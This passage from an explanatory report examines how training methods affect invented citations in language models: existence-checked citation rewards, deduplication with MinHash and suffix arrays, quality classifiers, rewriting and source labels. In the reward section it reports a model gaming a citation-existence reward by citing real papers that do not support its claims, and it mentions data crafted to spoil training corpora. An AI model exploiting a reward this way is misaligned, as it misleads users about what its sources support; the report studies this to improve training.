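These methods should carry over to citations if models have some internal information about which of their references are invented. Naboulsi found signs of such information in the 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier using the model's internal activity ranked a random fabricated citation above a random real one about 89% of the time, on questions it had not seen in training. A classifier trained to recognize true and false statements in general did no better than chance on citations, so the signal may be specific to references. It also doesn't show that the model "knows" a reference is fake in any fuller sense.

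### Rewarding citations that exist

Researchers can also reward real references directly, because a program can look them up. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. The program searched two databases for each reference and calculated the reward

*R* = (valid − 2 × invalid) ÷ total − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

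where the first three quantities are numbers of references. An answer with no references scored −1. Goyal trained the model on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each.

The training reduced the share of invented references, but only from 85.5% to 76.7%, while the number of references per answer rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.7. The improvement peaked after 750 training steps and then partly reversed, and a smaller model followed the same pattern.

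The reward was also poorly suited to such an inaccurate model. Goyal set the score for citing nothing at −1 to discourage silence. If a share *h* of references is invented, the main part of the reward is 1 − 3*h*, which falls below −1 once *h* exceeds two thirds. The best version averaged −1.31, so it would have scored better by citing nothing. It apparently didn't learn this because it almost always gave references and so had few examples of silence to learn from. A model honest about its sources would have declined to give references much more often.

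Encouragingly, the share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%, so the model left out many identifiers that it probably could not recall. It also cited better-known journals and studies more often. On an oncology question, it cited the relevant landmark trials, but on a more obscure question it cited famous papers on other subjects. Goyal's reward depended only on whether a cited paper existed, so the model could reduce fabricated citations by replacing them with real papers that did not support its claims.

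Rewards can include safeguards against such shortcuts. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, checks that citations in the text match the reference list and also checks them against outside evidence. The first check alone would miss an invented reference that appears in both the text and the list. The reward also penalizes answers that cite the same few sources too often, and usually limits them to between two and five references. These rules reduce the benefit of adding citations, which Naboulsi's preference model favoured.

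*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters to find the paper that belongs in a given passage by searching for it in at most five actions, instead of recalling it. The model must choose a paper it has retrieved from Semantic Scholar, and it is rewarded only for choosing the one the passage's author originally cited. Whatever its training corpus contained, it can't cite a nonexistent paper unless Semantic Scholar lists one. It can still choose a real paper that doesn't support the passage, and the paper the author originally cited may not support it either.

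## Does deduplication reduce invented sources?

Deduplication greatly reduces how much training text a model copies word for word, but it probably does little to stop a model from inventing sources. The usual methods leave many templated pages in the corpus. They also miss most repeated references, which are short and appear in otherwise different documents. Removing copies of accurate text might make a model invent more, though the evidence for this comes from small models and doesn't concern citations.

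### How the two main methods work

Lee and colleagues built tools for both methods. The first, exact-string removal, joins all the documents into one long sequence and builds a suffix array, the kind of alphabetical index that OLMoTrace uses. A program can then find copies of a passage by comparing neighbours in the index. If two neighbours share a string of at least 50 tokens, the program deletes it from one document and keeps the rest. The researchers found no accidental matches among the 25-token strings they inspected, and doubled the length to be safe.

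Near-duplicate matching compares whole pages, using a technique called MinHash:

1. Split each page into overlapping five-word sequences. A page of 200 words has 196 of them.
2. Use a hash function to turn each sequence into an effectively random number, and keep the smallest number for the page. Repeat this with 9,000 different functions.
3. Arrange the 9,000 numbers in 450 groups of 20. If two pages agree on all 20 numbers in at least one group, treat them as a possible match.
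4. For each possible match, calculate the actual overlap (shared sequences divided by all the distinct sequences in the two pages).
5. Calculate the edit similarity too. This is 1 minus the number of token changes that would turn one page into the other, divided by the length of the longer page. The pages count as duplicates if both scores exceed 0.8.
6. Join matching pages into clusters and keep one page from each.

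The grouping saves the program from comparing every pair of pages, of which C4 has about 67 quadrillion. For any one hash function, two pages have the same smallest number with a probability equal to their overlap, *s*. They become a possible match with probability

1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

which is over 99% for an overlap of 0.8, about 30% for 0.7 and less than 2% for 0.6.

### Two pages from one template

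Suppose two 200-word pages recommend a plumber and differ only in the plumber's two-word name and the one-word name of a town, each of which appears once. The name affects six of the five-word sequences and the town affects five, provided they are not close together or at the very start or end. The overlap is therefore

(196 − 11) ÷ (196 + 11) = 0.89

and near-duplicate matching catches the pair. Exact-string removal does too, because three changed words leave at least one unchanged stretch of 66 words or more. But it deletes only the shared stretches. If all of them are long enough, one of the pages shrinks to a plumber's name and a town.

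If the plumber's name appears three times, the overlap falls to 0.79 and near-duplicate matching misses the pair, even though 193 of the 200 words are the same.

Real templates can be much harder to catch. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) includes examples of pages from a school alumni site that were still in C4 after near-duplicate removal. Each begins "This is a placeholder page for", followed by a person's name, but the template's slots have been filled. Two of the pages have 87 words each and differ only in the name, which appears six times, and the school, which appears once.

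| Pair of pages | Overlap | Longest shared stretch | Near-duplicate matching | Exact-string removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber's name once, town once | 0.89 | At least 66 words | Catches it | Catches it |
| Plumber's name three times, town once | 0.79 | At least 39 words | Misses it | Depends on where the names fall |
| Alumni pages | 0.33 | 19 words | Misses it | Misses it |

Zhang and colleagues note that the alumni pages are close to the threshold for edit similarity. The program was still very unlikely to catch them, because it has only about a one in ten million chance of considering a pair with an overlap of 0.33.

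Deduplication is worst at catching short templated pages with many slots. These pages also give a model the most practice at filling slots per word. It is still a conjecture that templated pages teach a model to fill slots with inventions. If they do, deduplication leaves the pages most likely to teach this in the training data.

### Less copying

Near-duplicates made up 3.04% of documents in C4, 13.63% in the news corpus RealNews, and 0.39% in English Wikipedia. (C4's document counts before and after deduplication imply a slightly larger reduction, 3.9%.) C4's developers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still occurred 61,036 times. Removing exact duplicate strings deleted 7.18% of C4's tokens and 19.4% of RealNews's.

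Lee and colleagues then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They gave the models the first 32 tokens of various documents and counted how much of the output belonged to strings of at least 50 tokens from the training data. These are the results after one pass through the data:

| Source of the prompt | Original C4 | Near-duplicates removed | Repeated strings removed |
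|---|---|---|---|
| Training text with duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Training text without duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
| No prompt | 1.93% | 0.19% | 0.14% |

The first row shows a large reduction in copying, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A memorized quote by a public figure counted the same as a memorized advertisement. A model that no longer copies a passage has to write something else, which may be more or less accurate. If the passage contained a genuine reference, the model could well replace it with an invented one.

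Deduplication mainly addresses verbatim repetition, one of the three effects in the first section. It keeps one copy of a false page, but Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models rarely memorized text that occurred only once. Deduplication therefore makes a model less likely to memorize a repeated page, whether the page is true or false.

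### Why references mostly escape

Harzing and Kroonenberg found the Van der Geer reference in 398 papers. Near-duplicate matching would keep these papers, because they have little else in common. Exact-string removal would delete the reference only if it and any identical text around it totaled at least 50 tokens. The reference is about that long, and the entries around it differ between papers, so many copies would probably remain.

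Genuine references survive for the same reason. A famous paper cited in thousands of different reference lists keeps most of its mentions, so deduplication probably has little effect on how well a model recalls it.

Deduplication affects quotes more, because newspapers often print the same article. Many of the near-duplicates in RealNews were the same story published on several sites with slightly different formatting. If 200 newspapers carry a wire story, deduplication reduces 200 copies of each quote in it to one. This makes both genuine quotes and invented quotes from widely printed press releases harder for a model to learn.

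Deduplication can also separate a statement from its source. Lee and colleagues warn that attributions often recur across documents, so removing repeated strings might delete only the attribution, and a model would learn the content without it. *Dolma* (2024) describes deleting repeated paragraphs after removing repeated web addresses and identical documents, and its example of a repeated paragraph is the byline under all the articles by one author.

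If each byline formed its own paragraph, that rule could delete most of the 290,000 false bylines that He and Govindan found, but it would delete real reporters' bylines too. Training on a corpus with fewer of both might not make a model more honest about who wrote what.

### What is left behind

Even thorough deduplication doesn't prevent a model from memorizing heavily repeated text. Carlini and colleagues tested whether the three models that Lee's team had trained could reproduce the next 50 tokens of a passage from C4 exactly. Removing repeated strings cut the success rate from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original corpus, but made no difference for those that occurred more than about 100 times. The researchers suspect that the deduplication had missed some of the copies.

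Altered copies could explain this. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) hid ten versions of a 100-token sequence in each of 100 books and fine-tuned a model on the books. They then measured how often the model's predictions ranked a sequence it had trained on above a new one (chance would be 50%).

| Versions in the training text | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| One copy | 59% |
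| Ten versions, 32 tokens replaced in each | 68% |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens replaced in each | 87% |
| Ten exact copies | 90% |

The original sequence was always one of the ten versions. Replacing four evenly spaced tokens hardly weakened the model's memory of the original, but it was enough to make a search for shared strings of 50 tokens miss the copies. A template with a new name in each copy has much the same structure. Shilov and colleagues also found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences they collected from The Pile had at least one altered copy with at most four tokens replaced.

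Deduplication also leaves unique documents in place, which matters more for fabricated attributions. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on random quarters of a corpus and measured each document's effect by comparing the predictions of models trained on it with those of models that weren't. Training on an alumni page raised accuracy on that page by only 2 to 4 percentage points, because the models had already learned the template from similar pages. Documents with rare content had a much larger effect, and removing near-duplicates left most of them in the corpus. A news article with one invented expert is likely to be one of these documents.

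### Can repetition reduce invention?

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns argue that some repetition is useful. Kalai and Vempala's theorem sets a minimum hallucination rate that rises with the monofact rate and falls as a model becomes miscalibrated. Repeating some true facts miscalibrates a model by making it overconfident about them, so the model might invent less.

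They first tested this with a simple model that predicts each item only from the one before it. They trained it on 10,000 film facts, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Because the model predicts the year from the genre alone, it can easily give one drama the year of another. When the researchers varied how often facts recurred, the hallucination rate rose from almost zero to about 50% as the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%.

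Next, they kept the original sample, which left its monofact rate unchanged, but counted some of the facts one extra time. Repeating about 6% of the facts cut hallucinations by half in some cases. The benefit disappeared when they repeated every fact, because this left the relative frequencies unchanged.

They then fine-tuned four language models on invented biographies, each with a name and six other details, such as a birth date and an employer. In some runs, they repeated between 5% and 30% of the examples up to ten times, either early or late in training.

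| Model | Early repetition | Late repetition |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | Little change | About 40% fewer hallucinations |
| T5-Large | Little change | Fewer hallucinations |
| GPT-2 Medium and Large | 8–10% fewer hallucinations | More hallucinations |

The widely quoted 40% is the result for T5-Small, with 5% of the examples repeated ten times and a monofact rate of 27.65%. The T5 models have separate parts for processing input and generating output, while most chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2. For GPT-2, the best result was much smaller and late repetition did harm. Repeating examples both early and late didn't help any of the models.

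The 40% also concerns only biographies that the model wrote freely. When the researchers instead asked T5-Small to complete a particular person's details, its accuracy stayed about the same after late repetition, while the model trained without repetition kept improving. A user who asks for a source on a particular subject is making the second kind of request.

A model can also hallucinate less by favoring the facts it has seen most often, and Miao and Kearns warn that repetition might bias it this way. It could then cite the same few famous papers whatever the question. Goyal's model did something similar when rewarded for citing papers that exist. Such a model would fabricate fewer citations but cite more papers that don't support its claims.

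Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, reran the test of the simple model with made-up facts about who ate what and where. Repeating training examples reduced hallucinations only modestly and unevenly. The training set had only 200 examples, so this is a weak challenge to the original result, but it suggests that the benefit of repetition depends on the details of the setup.

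### Does this apply to pretraining?

All of these experiments used simple models or fine-tuning. The closest evidence from pretraining concerns VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model and adds random noise to training. A model trained this way may never learn a fact that appears only a few times.

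VaultGemma made more false claims than Gemma 3, a similar model of the same size without the privacy protection, rather than just leaving out rare facts. When the models were asked to write Wikipedia articles on scientific subjects, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. The noise added for privacy also makes VaultGemma worse in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. But the result fits the idea that a model tends to invent an answer when it has seen too few examples of a fact.

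Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented statements about capitals and varied how often each one appeared. Without privacy noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned statements that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. Under the strictest privacy settings, it learned none of the statements, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

However, repetition can make a model worse at predicting new text. For *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. In each run with repetition, repeated documents made up 10% of the training tokens, and the runs differed only in the size of the repeated set and the number of repeats. Moderate repetition did the most damage. The largest model did worst with around 100 to 150 repeats, when it predicted new text no better than a model trained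 without repetition using about two thirds of the computing power.

Repeating many documents a few times did less harm, as did repeating very few documents thousands of times. The test measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, not whether repetition made them more or less truthful. Even if leaving all duplicates in a corpus reduced invented sources, it would also make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

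### Which copies are worth keeping?

The findings on copying and on hallucination are compatible because they involve different kinds of repeated text. Lee's team removed duplicate text from web pages, where much of the repetition is advertisements and boilerplate. Miao and Kearns repeated facts that were true by design. An ideal method would remove most copies of empty templates and keep enough copies of true facts for a model to learn them.

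| Repeated text | Probable effect of removing copies | What the usual methods do |
|---|---|---|
| A forum's registration notice | Less copying and no loss of knowledge | Remove most copies |
| Short templated pages with many slots | Possibly less practice at inventing details | Miss many of them |
| A wire story with genuine quotes | Poorer recall of the quotes | Remove most copies |
| A placeholder reference in many different papers | Less repetition of the reference | Leave many copies |
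| A genuine reference in many different papers | Poorer recall of the reference | Leave many copies |

Current deduplication methods can't distinguish real sources from invented ones, because they compare text only with other text. They treat a wire story that quotes a real senator the same as a press release that quotes an invented dermatologist if both have the same number of copies.

Most recent developers deduplicate heavily. In the first version of *Dolma*, removing repeated web addresses eliminated 53.2% of documents, and removing identical documents eliminated 14.9% of the rest. Its successor, the corpus for *Olmo 3*, went through three stages, which removed exact copies, near-duplicates found with MinHash and repeated strings found with a suffix array. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that removes exact copies, then uses MinHash to find possible near-duplicates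 and edit distance to confirm them. The developers accept that this pipeline will sometimes delete pages that are not duplicates.

When two pages match, Beam's pipeline keeps the one that ranks higher for source and quality. This could help with attributions if, for example, it kept a news agency's original story over a garbled copy. But the ranking only chooses between versions of the same page, so a false page with no better version stays in the corpus.

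*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, comes closest to treating repetition as useful. Its developers used looser MinHash settings, 14 groups of 8 numbers, which would still flag a pair like the alumni pages only about 0.2% of the time. They kept one page from each cluster but recorded how many copies there had been, and later used these counts to decide which pages to repeat, a step they call "rehydration". Rehydration helped even in languages where deduplication had brought little or no improvement.

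The number of copies of a text is a poor guide to its truth, because people copy rumours and advertisements as well as good reporting. References are more useful because a program can look them up. A developer could remove references that match no real work and repeat some of the documents whose references do exist, without judging whether the rest of the text was true. The lookup would have the same gaps as the citation tests described earlier, so the developer would also remove references to some real but obscure works, which models already recall least reliably.

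## Do quality classifiers, rewriting or source labels help?

Quality classifiers probably do little to stop invented sources, because they score how a page reads without checking whether the people and works it names exist. Rewriting pages for training removes strange strings but, in the best available test, kept about two thirds of the misleading claims. Labels that identify the site each page came from are more promising. They help models learn from less text and let users steer the models, but the benchmarks behind these results did not require models to cite sources.

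### From web page to corpus

Suppose a crawler has saved three pages. The first is a half-built restaurant site with "lorem ipsum" below its opening hours. The second is a company announcement that thanks "[Client Name]" in the middle of a sentence. The third is a well-written 600-word news article that quotes Mikko Kopponen, the invented EFF expert.

Text extraction will probably keep the main text of all three. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, found that models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text did worse than models trained on text that an extraction program took from the raw pages. Extraction usually keeps the words of a link but not its address, so later filters can't follow the link to its source.

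Common Crawl leaves out some false text by accident, because it doesn't run the page code that ad networks use to insert most adverts. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million ad slots in its raw pages. A corpus is therefore unlikely to include an invented doctor from a banner advert, but it could include one from a sponsored article.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced C4, lists a rule that removes any page containing "lorem ipsum". Another rule, intended to remove computer code, removes any page with a curly bracket, so it also removes unfilled templates with slots such as "{city}".

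No C4 rule covers square brackets, so the company announcement stays. C4 would have deleted "[Client Name]" if it had been on its own line, because C4 keeps only lines that end with a mark such as a full stop or question mark. FineWeb's developers adopted the "lorem ipsum" and curly-bracket rules but not this punctuation rule, which removed about 30% of tokens. The "lorem ipsum" rule removed less than 0.5% in their test, so "lorem ipsum" text was already rare after the earlier filters.

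FineWeb also requires a program that identifies languages to give a page a score of at least 0.65 for English. Other common rules, which He and Govindan list from Dolma, drop pages with fewer than 50 words, pages that repeat a few phrases too often, and pages with fewer than two of eight common words such as "the" and "with". A page of nothing but Latin filler would probably fail several of these. (He and Govindan relaxed the rules for their own study, so the full set might have removed some of the AI-written pages they counted.)

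| Step | Site with "lorem ipsum" | Announcement with "[Client Name]" | Article with an invented expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| "Lorem ipsum" rule | Drops it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Rules on length and repetition | – | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| English filter | – | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Quality classifier | – | Depends mainly on style and topic | Depends mainly on style and topic |

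FineWeb's developers chose further rules by training small models on the filtered text and comparing their average scores on eight benchmarks. The three rules they added drop pages with too little punctuation, too many repeated lines or too many short lines, and together removed about 22% of tokens. The benchmarks test common sense and school or professional knowledge, and none requires the model to give a source. The developers would therefore have had no reason to adopt a rule against invented experts unless it also raised those scores.

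Filtering by line might catch more leftover placeholders. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used line-by-line labels from a language model to train a smaller model, which then scored the lines in part of FineWeb. In a sample of a million lines, 8% scored below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though their pages had passed FineWeb's filters. A method like this could delete the sentence with "[Client Name]" and keep the rest of the announcement. It would be much less likely to delete the Kopponen quote, because the quote is good English.

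*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested how well whole pipelines remove text that people generate to spoil training data. Text from a project called Poison Fountain survived the pipelines for three corpora at rates of 50.8% (C4), 13.0% (FineWeb) and 0.1% (DCLM-Baseline). The rates for ordinary crawled pages were 15.3%, 8.7% and 0.2%, but only 28.1% of those pages were in English. If nearly all the survivors were English, the pipelines kept about 54%, 31% and 0.7% of ordinary English pages. C4's pipeline therefore kept Poison Fountain text at about the same rate as ordinary English pages, while the two stricter pipelines removed a larger share of it than of ordinary English pages.

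Text that looks wrong is easier to remove than an otherwise normal article with an invented expert. The same researchers tested three tools that trap crawlers in endless generated pages, and at most 6.7% of that text survived filtering. One tool produces only titles, metadata and links, and a standard set of rules accepted 36.3% of its pages, compared with 98.3% of real web text.

### How developers build a quality classifier

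Much of DCLM-Baseline's strictness comes from a quality classifier, which its developers trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them labelled as good (*DataComp-LM*, 2024). The good half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic questions and answers for training assistants, and from popular posts in Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The other half was a random sample of filtered web pages. The developers then kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest.

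This kind of classifier roughly averages a learned number for every word on the page and turns the average into a score. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise DCLM's score the most, including "Why", "Answer:", "assistant.", "Question:" and "Describe". An expert's name has very little influence on the score. Replacing a real two-word name with an invented one in a 600-word article would change only two of the 600 numbers in the average.

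FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, instead defines quality as value in teaching schoolchildren. Its developers had Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 on this measure, then trained a small model to predict the scores. They applied the small model to all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. At that threshold, the small model had an F1 score of 82%, a measure that combines the share of good pages it found with the share of its choices that were good. A page counted as good if Llama 3 had scored it at least 3, so the 82% measures agreement with Llama 3.

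Llama 3 was instructed to award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, a clear and consistent style, and detailed reasoning. The instructions don't mention accuracy or sources. Llama 3 was also told to penalize material too advanced for schoolchildren, because the developers wanted to keep it from favouring highly technical pages. This may lower the scores of some pages with many references. Even so, models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting academic papers than models trained on FineWeb.

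| | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Model for good text | Synthetic answers and popular Reddit explanations | Pages that Llama 3 rated as educational |
| Pages kept | Top 10% | Score of 3 or more |
| What raises the score | Words typical of questions and answers | Clear, coherent school-level teaching |
| Whether it looks up sources | No | No |

Both teams chose their methods by comparing benchmark scores. The average score was 41.0 when the developers used DCLM's synthetic and Reddit examples to represent good text, and 35.7 when they used Wikipedia. That difference is a good reason to choose the DCLM examples for general ability, but the scores don't measure anything about sources.

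DCLM's developers also tried keeping only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how well connected a page is. In a comparison of smaller models, this lowered the average benchmark score from 27.5 to 26.1, while the word-based classifier raised it to 30.2. This kind of filter might still reduce the number of invented experts, since AI-written text is more common on poorly connected sites, but developers who choose filters by benchmark scores would reject it.

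Different classifiers also prefer different sites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) applied a FineWeb-Edu classifier and one based on DCLM to the same crawl and found that the two had only 368 of their top 1,000 domains in common. It therefore combined several classifiers to find more good pages. This also gives a page with an invented source more than one chance to be selected.

### Do the scores favour accurate text?

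Quality classifiers probably don't help much. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), researchers rebuilt an older filter, the classifier behind GPT-3's training data, which scored pages by their resemblance to books, Wikipedia and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They used it to score 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085).

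This null result is stronger evidence than usual because there were so many articles. If the test used all of them, a p-value of 0.085 means the share of articles above any given score differed by at most about two percentage points between reliable and unreliable articles. However, the ratings applied to outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish an accurate article.

Style and subject had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces in school newspapers, articles about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, so a political article with a false quote from a senator's invented adviser could easily score higher than an honest restaurant review. Doubling an article's length added about 9 points, and using "I" or "you" took away about 5.

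The newer FineWeb-Edu classifier is also sensitive to presentation. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to resemble Wikipedia articles. This reversed the classifier's decision for about 7% of the documents, letting in text it would otherwise have excluded. The experiment tested style in general, so a more direct test would add invented references to a page and measure whether its score rises.

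Some evidence suggests that quality classifiers favour AI-written text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that classifiers failed to separate generated from genuine text and scored some of the generated text higher. Their training examples may be part of the reason. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that many of the good examples used to train DCLM's classifier are synthetic, and *GneissWeb* (2025) describes using that classifier alongside another whose good examples also include synthetic text.

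AI-written pages also tend to have the tidy structure that FineWeb-Edu's instructions reward. In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) compared 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT with 11,250 posts that AI models wrote from the same briefs. The AI posts more often outlined their structure at the start, explained how things work in a confident institutional voice and ended with a summary. Madler, who works for a company in this field, did not run the posts through any training filter, so it is only a guess that they would score well.

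However, FineWeb-Edu's classifier may also remove many AI-written pages because of their subjects. It favours history and education over business, travel and real estate, and AI-written text is most common on commercial sites. These results don't show whether the classifier raises or lowers the share of AI text overall.

### Does quality filtering reduce hallucination?

There is little evidence on this. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used quality filtering as a comparison in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a study of source labels. They pretrained one model on DCLM-Baseline and another on text that DCLM's classifier had filtered again, keeping the top 70%. The second filter raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, from 35.2 to 37.8.

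That increase could easily be due to chance. The test has about 800 questions, so a gap of two or three points between two models is within the normal range of error, and the researchers trained each model only once. Training on 50% more text without the second filter produced the same 37.8. TruthfulQA also doesn't require sources, and a model can reject a popular myth and still invent a paper to support its answer.

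Filtering for truth is a more direct approach, and the fine-tuning results described earlier suggest that it can work. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* removed incorrect claims from the training documents and merged the rest. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu instead accept or reject whole pages, without comparing them with a reference work.

Very large models may need less data filtering to develop general ability. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that with enough computing power, a model trained on raw Common Crawl would outperform models trained on any of the filtered versions tested. This could take up to about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and the researchers still expect filtering to matter when computing power is limited. Their models had no post-training, and their text came from before 2023, so it contained little AI writing. A model can also score higher on benchmarks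 and still invent sources.

### How much gets through

Graf and colleagues estimated how often false or biased text in web comments would remain after the filtering pipeline used to build Olmo 3's corpus. They replaced real comments in saved copies of web pages with short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, then ran the pages through each step of the pipeline.

| Step | Share kept at this step | Share remaining |
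|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 20.7% |
| English filter | 40.4% | 8.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 3.9% |

Document-level deduplication had no effect, presumably because the comments were on pages that otherwise had little in common.

The filters removed most of the pages, but for reasons that had little to do with the comments. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% survived, compared with 5.5% of those with the replacements, not a significant difference. The filters evaluate whole pages, and the replacements averaged only about 38 words. The English filter alone removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, so an English page is more likely to survive than the table suggests. If English pages pass the remaining filters at about the same rate as others, roughly one in seven would survive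 after extraction.

One of the researchers' test comments claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. It passed every filter, and the quality score was about 300 times the minimum for its topic, which was education and jobs. (The pipeline sets a separate minimum for each topic, and this one was very low.)

An invented quote in a news article or a nonexistent reference in a real paper is also hard to filter out, since most of the surrounding text is ordinary. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could strip out comments or filter them separately. This would remove the claim about Australia but not the quote from Kopponen, which is in the body of the article. The exact percentages apply only to comments and to one pipeline.

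### What happens when a model rewrites the page?

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, to turn clumsy text into clean prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. They split each page into paragraphs of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

| Text on the original page | Pages where it survived |
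|---|---|
| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| A meaningless code word | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

The rewriting removed almost everything that no human would write and kept most of what sounded reasonable. It would probably also remove a leftover such as INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30. But a model rewriting "according to Dr. [Name]" into good English could supply a name instead of deleting the phrase, which would turn the placeholder into a fabricated attribution.

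The test did not measure whether attributions survived. Some of the claims had one, such as "studies show", but the AI judge checked only whether the claim was still there. If rewriting drops a claim's source, a model trained on the new text can't learn from it who made the claim. Rewriting could also reword genuine quotes, as the tools for disguising AI text described earlier often did, because GPT-4o-mini's instruction to paraphrase didn't tell it to keep them unchanged.

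Rewriting one paragraph at a time could cause further damage. News articles usually give a speaker's full name and job once and only the surname after that. A later paragraph alone doesn't identify "Kopponen", so a model rewriting it might leave the name as it is or add a plausible title. Rewriting might also turn a reference list into sentences, which would separate the references from the claims they support.

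Rewriting could even make false claims easier to learn. Suppose a developer makes three versions of each page, and each version has an independent 65.3% chance of keeping a claim. At least one version would keep the claim about 96% of the time (1 − 0.347³), and on average about two would. Several versions of one page would also provide the variety that helped models learn invented facts in the experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Rewriting would probably make the accurate claims that survive it easier to learn too.

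A Wikipedia-like tone was enough to reverse some of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decisions, so a developer who rewrites pages before scoring them may let in more unreliable ones. Rewriting would also remove some clues to a page's reliability that a model could learn from, such as the breathless style of a spam site.

### Telling the model where text came from

A source label keeps the original text and adds a clue about where it came from. MeCo, a method from Gao and colleagues, puts a line with the web domain, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", before each document during the first 90% of pretraining. The model can use the label to predict the document, but it is not trained to predict the label itself. The last 10% of pretraining has no labels, so that the model also works without them.

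The researchers trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. The labels raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 55.7 to 56.7. Adding another 80 billion tokens of ordinary text gave the same gain, so a model with labels needed a third less text. The unlabelled final stage was essential, because a model that had labels throughout training scored only 50.3 when tested without them.

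The TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2 to 38.5, one of the larger gains. This is encouraging, but the gain has the same weaknesses as the one from quality filtering. The benchmarks included science questions, common-sense puzzles and sentence completion, and none required the model to name a source.

Labels also let a user steer the finished model by putting a web address before a question. On a common-sense test, the MeCo model scored 60.9 with the address of a trivia site, 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7 with no address. Gao and colleagues found that addresses they had made up, such as factquizmaster.com, also helped, so the model apparently responds to what an address suggests and not only to sites it has learned about. A user could perhaps reduce invented citations by starting with the address of a good medical journal. But because journals contain many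 references, the model might also produce more of them and get them wrong just as often.

When the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, they found that the labels worked mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A model could therefore learn that one group of pages is unusual without being told which sites are trustworthy. This might work well for the site that quoted nonexistent EFF staff, because the invented names would appear under a single label and the model could learn to expect them mainly there.

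Source labels would help much less with false references in scientific papers. Most papers in PubMed Central have genuine references, and the nonexistent references carry the same label as the real ones. Labeling each journal or paper would be more precise, but in many papers with false references, most of the references are real. Developers would then have to look up and label each reference individually.

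In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tested how detailed a label has to be. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu text with different labels and compared the models' average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, about ten times finer | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 |
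| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Web domain only | 47.2 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |

A model trained with full web addresses or fine-grained quality scores needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. Coarse labels made no difference. If the same is true of reliability, labelling sites simply as "trusted" or "untrusted" may be too coarse to help. However, the quality score in these tests was FineWeb-Edu's measure of educational value, so the tests don't show what a label for accuracy would do.

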